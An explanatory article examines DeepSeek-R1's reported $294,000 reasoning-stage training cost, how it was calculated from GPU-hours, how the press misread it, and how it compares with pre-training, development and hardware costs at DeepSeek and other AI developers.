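# DeepSeek-R1's reported $294,000 training cost and what frontier AI costs

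## What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. On January 20, 2025, the company released R1, a "reasoning" model, which is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, and published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and use commercially.

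In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of how the model was trained, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A table in its supplement lists the training cost as $294,000. The January 2026 version of the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same table and most of the detail needed to break down the figure.

DeepSeek trained R1 in two phases, pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The result is a base model, which can continue any passage but hasn't yet been trained to solve problems. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, or weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. In RL, the model tries to solve problems,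 a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce what scored well.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted in January 2025 that public discussion of R1 often confused the two phases. The $294,000 doesn't include any pre-training. Training V3 had already taken 2,788,000 hours of chip time and cost about $5.6 million, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quotes from DeepSeek's V3 report.

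### From V3-Base to R1

A third technique, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes in between the rounds of RL. It is further training on example questions with chosen answers. DeepSeek combined SFT and RL in this order:

1. It applied RL directly to V3-Base, using problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. The result was R1-Zero, a strong reasoner with obvious faults. Its working was hard to read and slipped between English and Chinese, and it was weak at ordinary writing.
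2. It had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each, kept the solutions that were correct and legible, and had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these "cold-start" examples.
3. It put the fine-tuned model through a first RL stage of its own, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. It used the model from that stage to generate a much larger set of worked solutions, again keeping only correct ones. With material left over from V3's own fine-tuning, this came to 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
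5. It ran a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. This one also covered general requests, for which separate "reward models" scored how helpful and how harmless the answers were. The model that came out is R1.

Both rounds of fine-tuning started afresh from V3-Base. R1 therefore contains none of R1-Zero's weights and inherited only text that R1-Zero had written.

The RL itself works by comparison within a group. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each one a reward by fixed rules: a point if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and a further reward for laying out the working in the required format. Each answer's reward is then set against those of the other 15:

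advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

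DeepSeek researchers had devised this method, group relative policy optimization, in earlier work on mathematics. The usual alternative requires a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Omitting that network saves memory and computation. Most of the remaining computation goes to generating answers, because the model must produce all 16 token by token before it can learn from them.

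### The table and its arithmetic

DeepSeek counted the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip, or GPU, running for one hour. The chips were H800s, which the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. In the table below, the GPU-hours and the $2 row come from DeepSeek's table. The figures for the other two prices are the GPU-hours multiplied by each price.

| | R1-Zero | Creating SFT data | R1 | Total |
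|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU-hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
| At $1 an hour | $101,000 | $5,000 | $41,000 | $147,000 |
| At $2 an hour (DeepSeek's assumption) | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |
| At $4 an hour | $404,000 | $20,000 | $164,000 | $588,000 |

Training R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours. Training R1 took the same 512 chips "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", which adds 40,960 GPU-hours. Four full days is 96 hours, but using that figure would raise the total cost only from $294,000 to about $311,000.

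The price matters more. The $2 an hour is an assumed rent, and the total is proportional to it. For comparison, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) priced other groups' training runs at $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for the H100, a chip much like the H800 but with faster links between chips. Those were the cloud company RunPod's on-demand rates in April 2026. At those rates, R1's 147,000 hours would cost between $366,000 and $395,000. A customer who rents 512 chips for more than a week would normally pay less than the on-demand rate, so $2 looks like a fair assumption.

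Training R1-Zero accounted for 69% of the money. It was the paper's main scientific result, since it showed that a base model can learn to reason from RL alone, but it contributed only a few thousand cold-start examples to R1. DeepSeek has also published R1-Zero's weights. By DeepSeek's figures, anyone who started with those weights and repeated the later steps would spend the remaining $92,000.

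The $294,000 paid for more than RL. The 5,000 hours in the middle column went to producing examples for fine-tuning, and R1's column probably includes the fine-tuning runs.

DeepSeek attributes the 80 hours only to "the training phase of DeepSeek-R1", which could mean both RL stages and both rounds of fine-tuning, or only some of them. The figure is compatible with all four being included. R1-Zero took 198 hours for 10,400 steps, or about 69 seconds a step. At that pace, 80 hours would allow about 4,200 steps. The second RL stage took 1,700, which would leave about 2,500 for the first, whose length DeepSeek does not give.

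The fine-tuning is too small to change the total much. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Epoch AI calculates from DeepSeek's report that V3's pre-training took about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At the same rate, the main round of fine-tuning would have taken between 1,600 and 2,300 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $5,000.

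It is also unclear whether the $294,000 includes training the reward models for the second RL stage, because the cost table has no column for them. Each is as large as R1. DeepSeek trained them on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 single answers, none longer than 8,192 tokens. Even if every answer had been that long, the training would have taken about 350 GPU-hours.

DeepSeek used V3 to polish the cold-start examples, compare pairs of answers for the reward model, and judge whether solutions matched the reference. V3's contribution is harder to estimate because DeepSeek hasn't published how many calls this took or whether the 5,000 hours include them.

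### Work without a price

The paper also describes work that clearly lies outside the table. Before the full-size runs, DeepSeek tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the table counts only H800 hours. Even earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their scores on a mathematics contest did not improve. DeepSeek also tried and abandoned two other approaches. In one, a reward model scored each step of the reasoning. In the other, the model searched through possible continuations, as a chess program searches through moves.

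These experiments may have been expensive. As a comparison for the paper, DeepSeek used RL to train Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another Chinese developer, for more than 10,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, as for R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-32B uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so the arithmetic per token is nearly the same. The comparison run may therefore have needed a large fraction of the computation used for R1-Zero. The table doesn't list this run, a similar run on a 7-billion-parameter model, or a trial in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming.

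The same goes for six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1, which it made by distillation (fine-tuning existing models on the 800,000 examples). It also goes for the human annotators, who rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning by hand, checked the versions that a language model then produced in the same style, and verified examples for the later fine-tuning.

The paper does not mention any full-size runs that crashed or that DeepSeek had to restart, though a project of this scale would usually have had some. It also does not mention salaries, although it lists 18 core contributors and many others.

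### An estimate from outside

Eight months before the table appeared, Epoch AI tried to estimate the same cost. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no GPU hours or prices, so Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations instead. It multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question, the tokens per answer, V3's 37 billion active parameters, and 8 operations per parameter per token. Four of those operations are for generating the answer and four are for learning from it.

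Charts in the paper suggested that training took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the number of questions and answers per step, so Epoch AI took it from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. From these figures, it calculated a total of 6.1 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI then assumed that the chips ran at about 23% of their maximum arithmetic speed, as they had in V3's pre-training. At $2 an hour per chip, the cost was about $1 million. R1's later stages might have doubled that, but the numbers taken from the earlier work might equally have been too high, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3.

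The full paper later supplied the missing numbers.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | R1-Zero as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in all | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost of chip time | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost per answer | about $0.002 | about $0.04 |

Neither source gives the total number of answers or the cost per answer, so both are calculated from the other rows. Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many answers and about a twentieth of the true cost per answer. These errors largely cancelled, leaving its estimate too high by a factor of five for R1-Zero and a little over three for the reasoning stage as a whole.

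The comparison does not support the suspicion, common in early 2025, that DeepSeek was understating its costs. The smaller number of answers more than accounts for the gap between the $294,000 bill and an independent estimate of $1 million. For the amount of work DeepSeek describes, $202,000 is a surprisingly high price.

Longer answers explain only part of it. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. Their length jumped when the cap rose, so the average over the whole run must have been above 4,000. Long answers also cost more per token, because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. But if Epoch AI's formula is extended to longer answers, the average would have had to reach about 30,000 tokens to make an answer 20 times as expensive. That is just under the cap for most of the run, and far above anything Epoch AI saw in the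 charts.

Most of the rest probably comes from idle chips. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the same formula and the reported number of answers imply that DeepSeek's 512 chips did only about 1% of the arithmetic they could have done, or about 3% if answers averaged 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI had considered idle hardware and calculated that chip use would have to fall to about 5% of capacity before RL cost as much as pre-training. It dismissed a figure that low as unrealistic.

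DeepSeek's description of the process makes the low figure easier to believe. The model wrote answers in rounds of 8,192, and each round supplied 16 training steps. That makes 650 rounds in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes a round. In January 2025, DeepSeek's public service generated R1's text at about 50 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, a 32,768-token answer would take 11 minutes, and most of the other answers in the round would finish long before it. DeepSeek used a technique for drafting several tokens at once, partly to shorten the wait for the longest answers. Scoring and learning followed in separate phases, and between phases the system had to remove one set of models from the chips' memory and load another. Pre-training has none of these interruptions because all the text is available from the start, so the chips can process it in large, even batches.

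The number of answers is somewhat uncertain. Guo and colleagues equate the 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training questions, which would imply 208,000 questions. The preprint lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. If R1-Zero made 1.6 passes through those instead, it would have written about 2 million answers at about $0.10 each, and the chips would have been even more idle.

Estimates of this kind remain common. In a later comparison of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI calculates cost by dividing the number of operations by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed actually used, then multiplying the resulting hours by the hourly rent. The method is sound for pre-training, because developers have published enough about their runs to give a good idea of that share. For RL, it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even with better information about the other inputs.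 If Epoch AI had known the true number of answers in January 2025 and kept its other assumptions, it would have estimated the cost of R1-Zero at about $10,000, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported. To work out the cost of an RL run, an outsider needs to know how many chips the developer used and for how long.

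## How the figure was reported and read

### The $6 million of January 2025

DeepSeek gave no cost figure for R1 until almost eight months after releasing it. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 22, 2025, had no cost table, so journalists used the $5.6 million figure that DeepSeek had published for V3 weeks before R1 came out. McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. Scientific American also gave "less than $6 million" as DeepSeek's own figure for the new model.

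On January 27, investors sold shares in AI hardware suppliers. Nvidia fell by almost 17% and lost $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. This was the largest one-day loss ever for a US company, CNBC reported in a story carried by NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that two chip companies also fell, Broadcom by more than 19% and TSMC by more than 15%. It is hard to tell how much of the sell-off the $6 million figure caused. CNBC attributed it to worries about competition, and R1 would have been a strong competitor at any training cost, since anyone could download it for free.

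Some investors objected to the number at once. Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management wrote on X that it was misleading, because DeepSeek had said in its own report that the number left out earlier research and trial runs. He thought R1's price to users, 93% below o1's, was the more important news. But even Baker took the number to be for R1 and, as McKenna quotes him, wrote of getting a model of R1's quality from "a $6m run".

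### The coverage of September 2025

The $294,000 that DeepSeek published in September was for the reasoning stage, meaning everything DeepSeek did to get from V3-Base to R1, which the January figure had left out. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, and the reasoning stage makes up 5% of that. The main text of the *Nature* article gives no cost. Its one sentence on the subject refers readers to the supplement.

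In *Nature*'s own news story, which also ran in Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Elizabeth Gibney reported the $294,000, added that it came on top of about $6 million for the base model, and compared the total with the tens of millions that rival models supposedly cost. The line under the headline was less careful, stating that a Chinese start-up had made "the market-shaking LLM for $300,000".

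A Reuters story carried by CTV News opened with the $294,000 figure and did not mention V3. It set the figure beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. It also described training costs as what a company spends on running a large group of chips to process huge quantities of text and code, often for months. That is a fair description of pre-training, which the $294,000 doesn't cover.

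Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* also presented $294,000 as the cost of the model and did not mention a base model. It attributed the low cost to DeepSeek's use of trial-and-error learning in place of expensive human-annotated examples. That can't be the reason, because DeepSeek's table covers only chip time and would not reflect any savings on annotators. The figure is low mainly because the table leaves out pre-training.

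The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* was only a few paragraphs long, but it said the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3. It put that cost at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, without mentioning DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million.

Several outlets also got the amount of work wrong. Parameter reported that R1 had cost $294,000 "using 512 Nvidia H800 chips over 80 hours", and TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* paired the same numbers. They don't fit together:

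512 chips × 80 hours × $2 an hour = $81,920

The 80 hours were only the last part of the work that cost $294,000. The full sum also covers R1-Zero and the creation of the fine-tuning data, and it would keep 512 chips running for 12 days. If it had covered only the 80 hours, each chip would have had to rent for about $7.18 an hour. The mistake of attributing the whole sum to those 80 hours probably started with Reuters, which wrote that R1 "was trained for a total of 80 hours". In DeepSeek's supplement, the sentence just before the 80-hour figure gives the 198 hours for R1-Zero.

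### Whether the figures measure the same thing

Much of the enthusiasm rested on an argument that the news reports seldom spelled out:

1. R1 matched the frontier, meaning the most capable models of its time.
2. R1 cost $294,000 to train.
3. The figures for American models, such as Altman's $100 million, measure the same thing.
4. So frontier capability is cheap, and American companies are overspending.

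One commenter on Slashdot's story *China's DeepSeek Says Its Hit AI Model Cost Just $294,000 To Train* subtracted $294,000 from $100 million and joked that Altman and friends "get to pocket $99,706,000". The subtraction is valid only if both figures cover the same kind of spending.

| Figure | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | R1 | Chip time for the reasoning stage, at an assumed $2 an hour |
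| $5.6 million | V3 | Chip time for the final training run, nearly all of it pre-training, also at $2 an hour |
| Tens of millions | Unnamed rivals | Outsiders' impression of the cost, with no list of what it includes |
| More than $100 million | GPT-4 | "Foundational model training", with no list of what it includes |
| $100 billion | Future models | A projection of what building one could cost |

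Altman made the $100 million remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Scientific American reports that he was talking about GPT-4. OpenAI had to pre-train GPT-4 from scratch, as DeepSeek did V3, so the closest comparison is between GPT-4's cost and the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together. GPT-4 cost at least 17 times that amount. The headlines implied at least 340 times, because they used only the $294,000 for R1.

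A factor of 17 is still large, but part of the gap may come from differences in what the figures include. Altman didn't specify whether the $100 million was for one successful run or also for failed runs, data and staff. GPT-4 was also 21 months older than V3, and training had become cheaper in the meantime. The proper comparison for the $294,000 would be what OpenAI spent turning one of its own base models into o1. OpenAI had not published that, and Reuters noted that the company had given no detailed figures for any of its releases.

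The comparison in ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* is weaker. In mid-2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the OpenAI rival Anthropic, projected that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. ITPro wrote that DeepSeek's paper appeared to have "completely shot down" this claim. But DeepSeek reported the cost of an existing model, while Amodei was forecasting what companies would spend on future ones. One company can reproduce existing capabilities cheaply while another spends more than ever to go beyond them. Refuting the projection would require evidence about spending on the largest new models, which R1's cost table does not contain. ITPro did mention the $6 million for the base model, but set it aside in the next sentence with the word "Regardless".

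Gibney's comparison is the fairest because she included the cost of the base model. Its weakness is that her figure for the other models, "tens of millions", is hearsay, and she doesn't name the models.

### What the enthusiasts got right

DeepSeek published a breakdown of its figure, so anyone who thinks $2 per GPU-hour is too low can recalculate the total with a different rate. Readers can't do the same with Altman's $100 million figure, because he didn't provide a breakdown.

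The $294,000 figure was also the one some readers needed. DeepSeek had already released V3 for anyone to download, so another laboratory could start from it and pay only for the reasoning stage. A commenter on Slashdot defended the table on these grounds, arguing that readers of a technical paper, unlike readers of a business report, want to know what training a similar model on their own chips would cost.

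During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, Guo and colleagues report. That run accounts for $202,000 of the total. The method also seems to work for other laboratories. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Gibney that their attempts to replicate it suggested that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in the same Scientific American article that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1.

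Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on a good base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the R1 paper, explained why in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. RL makes right answers more likely, but the base model must already be able to produce some of them, or there is nothing to reward. V3-Base could do this because DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million training it. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which RL can unlock given hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power.

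A narrower version of the enthusiasts' claim therefore holds, which is that adding strong reasoning to a good base model was cheap in 2025. This was new information, and it was useful to every laboratory that had such a model or could download one.

### What peer review could check

ITPro wrote that DeepSeek "appears vindicated" now that R1 had become the first peer-reviewed large language model. But the doubts raised in January were mostly about other things, including the $6 million figure, which came from the separate report on V3, and the company's supply of chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. The *Nature* paper describes training on 512 H800s. A company with 50,000 H100s could also have trained R1 on 512 H800s, so the paper neither confirms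 nor refutes Wang's claim.

Referees could check the $294,000 only in part. They can confirm that the GPU-hours in the text match those in the table, and can ask whether they are plausible for the training the paper describes. But referees don't normally see a company's accounts or computer logs, so they have to take the hours on trust. There may also be no invoice to check, because the price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption and DeepSeek may never have paid anyone $294,000.

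According to Gibney, DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by toning down language that made the model sound human and by adding information on safety and technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. She does not list cost among the changes, although DeepSeek added the cost table between the January preprint and the September article. *Nature* published the supplement that contains the table with a notice that the material was unedited.

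The referees did press DeepSeek on whether it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which was as hard to verify as the cost. DeepSeek's researchers told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Tunstall said afterwards that he couldn't be 100% sure, but that replications elsewhere made the answer credible. For the cost, the nearest equivalent to those replications is Epoch AI's independent estimate of $1 million, which supports the general size of the figure better than peer review does.

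*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a later post on a Springer Nature website, introduces a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that questions the R1 paper's claims of cost-efficiency and its review process. The post's main complaint is that DeepSeek did not disclose where its training data came from. The commentary also recommends independent auditing. An auditor with access to the chip logs could verify the reported 147,000 hours, which a referee cannot do.

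### The misreading in late 2026

The $6 million figure was still being cited in November 2026, when DeepSeek had just closed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan and Chinese media reported that it was preparing to list its shares. In *DeepSeek, What's the Rush?*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Pu Fan (2026) looks back at what American investors had said on podcasts in early 2025. Pu writes that the most popular claim at the time was that DeepSeek had needed only about $6 million to train a model as good as OpenAI's.

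Pu treats this as a misreading and cites the investor Elad Gil, who said on the podcast *No Priors* in February 2025 that the number mainly covered computing for one stage of training. Gil's point applies even more strongly to the $294,000. A summary at the top of the article adds that the real cost may have been hundreds of millions of dollars. At $2 an hour, that would pay for at least 100 million GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reported fewer than 3 million for V3 and R1 together. The larger figure therefore has to include spending beyond those GPU-hours, such as research, salaries and the purchase of chips.

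## From one training run to the cost of developing a model

A figure of $294,000 and one of hundreds of millions of dollars can both be right if they measure different costs. Final-run cost is the chip time for the training runs that produced the released model, priced at an assumed rental rate. It is roughly what another laboratory would pay to repeat those runs. Development cost adds the experiments, failed runs, data and staff, so it measures what it took to develop the model. Capital cost is what a developer pays to buy and house its chips, whatever it uses them for, and it indicates how much a company must own to do this kind of work.

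The table lists several measures of what R1 cost, starting with the narrowest. The three largest figures come from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), in which SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated what DeepSeek had spent on hardware.

| Answer | What this step adds | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| $82,000 | R1's own training, starting from V3-Base and finished fine-tuning data | Final run |
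| $294,000 | R1-Zero and the creation of the fine-tuning data | Final run |
| $5.87 million | V3, including the base model | Final run |
| $26 million to $61 million | Experiments and unreleased models, if DeepSeek divided its spending as three other developers did | Development (chip time only) |
| More than $500 million | All hardware bought over the company's history, as a minimum | Capital |
| $1.6 billion | A higher estimate, for all the servers DeepSeek could use | Capital |
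| $2.5 billion | The cost of operating those servers | Capital and operation |

### V3's training bill

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours into three phases. Pre-training took 2,664,000 hours, or $5.328 million at $2 an hour. Another 119,000 hours ($238,000) went to training the model to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. The fine-tuning and RL that turned the base model into a chat assistant took 5,000 hours ($10,000).

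DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days and finished pre-training in less than two months. The run was unusually smooth, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and pay to repeat part of the training.

The report states that these costs include only V3's "official training". They exclude earlier research and "ablation experiments" on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The table also excludes salaries because it counts only chip time.

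Epoch AI checked whether the reported hours were enough for the job. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from it:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek used. To do the work in the 2,664,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, the chips had to average about 23% of that speed, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had reported a quarter as many hours, the chips would have had to average 91%, which would be hard to believe.

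Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model like V3. V3 is a "mixture of experts". At most of its layers, each token passes through one block of parameters that all tokens share and through 8 of 256 others, the "routed experts", which are spread across many chips. The chips therefore spend a lot of time exchanging data. Epoch AI roughly calculated that just sending tokens to their experts could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and that including the other transfers would have made the total several times higher. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by having the chips compute while data was in transit, and arranged for nearby experts to work on the same tokens.

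Some people doubted the figure because V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much computation to train. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better architecture and possibly better data.

The check relies partly on DeepSeek's reported figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but not the training tokens, and twice as many tokens would have required twice as much computation. Epoch AI considered the figure reasonable for a model of V3's size.

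A second calculation, in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), gives a similar result. Its general formulas predict that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, almost entirely because the paper assumes a lower price per GPU-hour, about $1.16. The formulas use DeepSeek's own figure for V3's size, so the agreement supports the reported GPU-hours more than it supports the reported size.

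### Costs that V3 and R1 share

V3 and R1 each helped to produce the other, although adding V3's $5.576 million to R1's $294,000 treats them as separate, consecutive projects. DeepSeek fine-tuned the chat version of V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-series model, to give it some of that model's tendency to check and reconsider its work. DeepSeek therefore already had a working reasoning model when it released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1.

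The 5,000 hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's fine-tuning and RL can't include training a reasoning model of that size, because R1-Zero alone took 101,000. The cost of the model that taught V3 appears in R1's table if that model was R1-Zero or an early version of R1, but it may not appear in either table if the model was an older prototype.

DeepSeek also used V3 to produce training data for R1. V3 supplied some of R1's fine-tuning examples and, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes, wrote out a line of thought for some of the non-reasoning tasks. It also judged each of the 66,000 pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward model four times, which took at least 264,000 judgments.

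How much of V3's cost to assign to R1 is therefore a matter of convention. Assigning all of it to R1 gives a total of $5.87 million, which is the right figure for a laboratory that has no base model. But V3 was also a separate product. If its cost is divided equally between the two models, R1's total is about $3.1 million.

### The estimate for the whole company

Patel and colleagues published their estimate on January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1's release. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, another version for the Chinese market. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million.

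The estimate is based partly on history. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before US export controls, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. For Hopper chips, the article gives counts of about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, along with orders for "many more" H20s. For more detail, it refers readers to another SemiAnalysis product, the Accelerator Model.

That leaves about 30,000 of the 50,000 chips without a specific count, and some of those may have been on order. The $1.6 billion comes from the article's analysis, but the article expresses more confidence in a much lower figure, using the word "confident" for the claim that DeepSeek spent more than $500 million on hardware.

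The figures DeepSeek published in September undercut their argument that the company had left R1's computing budget out of the January paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had. They expected creating synthetic training data to be especially demanding, but DeepSeek reported spending only 5,000 GPU-hours on it. It also reported using 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek could have left something out, but the work it reported would not have required a large hidden supply of chips.

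Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't give the cost of R1, because DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, and the two companies also used them for trading, serving users and research. The 20,000 H800s and H100s in the estimate have about the same computing power per chip, so together they could in principle have supplied all 2.9 million GPU-hours reported for V3 and R1 in about six days. Counting the full price of the chips as the cost of R1 would therefore greatly overstate it.

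Adding the $5.87 million to the $1.6 billion would count part of the hardware twice. The $2 hourly rent DeepSeek assumed already covers some of the hardware, because a company that rents out chips has to recover what it paid for them. If SemiAnalysis's $944 million covers four years of operation, buying and running each of the 50,000 chips for that long would cost about $51,000. That is $1.45 an hour if the chip were never idle, somewhat less than the assumed rent.

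A company that couldn't rent the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have to buy them. At SemiAnalysis's average of $32,000 per chip, which includes a share of the server, they would cost about $66 million. That is more than ten times the rent for the training run, but the company would still have the chips afterwards.

### Whether DeepSeek's figure was misleading

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to presenting the price of one part as the cost of a whole product. They said it leaves out, for example, the development of multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek invention that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. That work took a team several months, plus chip time for experiments. They also reported that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, so four or five such salaries would exceed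 V3's training bill.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar criticism in 2025. He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training, which is a fraction of the total.

This describes the number correctly, and DeepSeek had said much the same in the V3 report before anyone objected. The figure is wrong only if it is taken as the cost of developing V3. It is the right kind of figure for what repeating the training run would cost, and the two outside calculations support it. It is also the kind that outsiders can most easily estimate for other companies' models, because it depends on model size and the amount of data.

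DeepSeek could have been clearer, though. The V3 report gives the GPU-hours for "its full training" in the abstract without mentioning any exclusions, and lists them only pages later, after a paragraph praising the model's low training cost. *DeepSeek-R1* is less clear still. Its passage on training cost mentions the preparatory experiments on A100s, but doesn't state that the total excludes them or that it excludes the cost of V3.

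### What other developers spend beyond the final run

OpenAI also has a gap between final-run cost and development cost, which Epoch AI estimated from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024. According to the documents, OpenAI's spending that year included $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, an accounting charge that spread a larger expense over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and estimated total research and development (R&D) spending at $5 billion.

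It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the total for all the models is very uncertain. The central estimate for that total was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D compute. The accounting assumption matters less, because spreading the research charge over three years would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the share to about 8%.

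In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of the cost of the companies' final runs. The dollar figures for final runs below are each company's R&D compute spending multiplied by the estimated share that went to final runs.

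| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals, so only their final-run costs are estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share of MiniMax's total falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed total covers fees to outside computing providers but not any hardware of its own, so its true final-run share may be lower than 12.3%.

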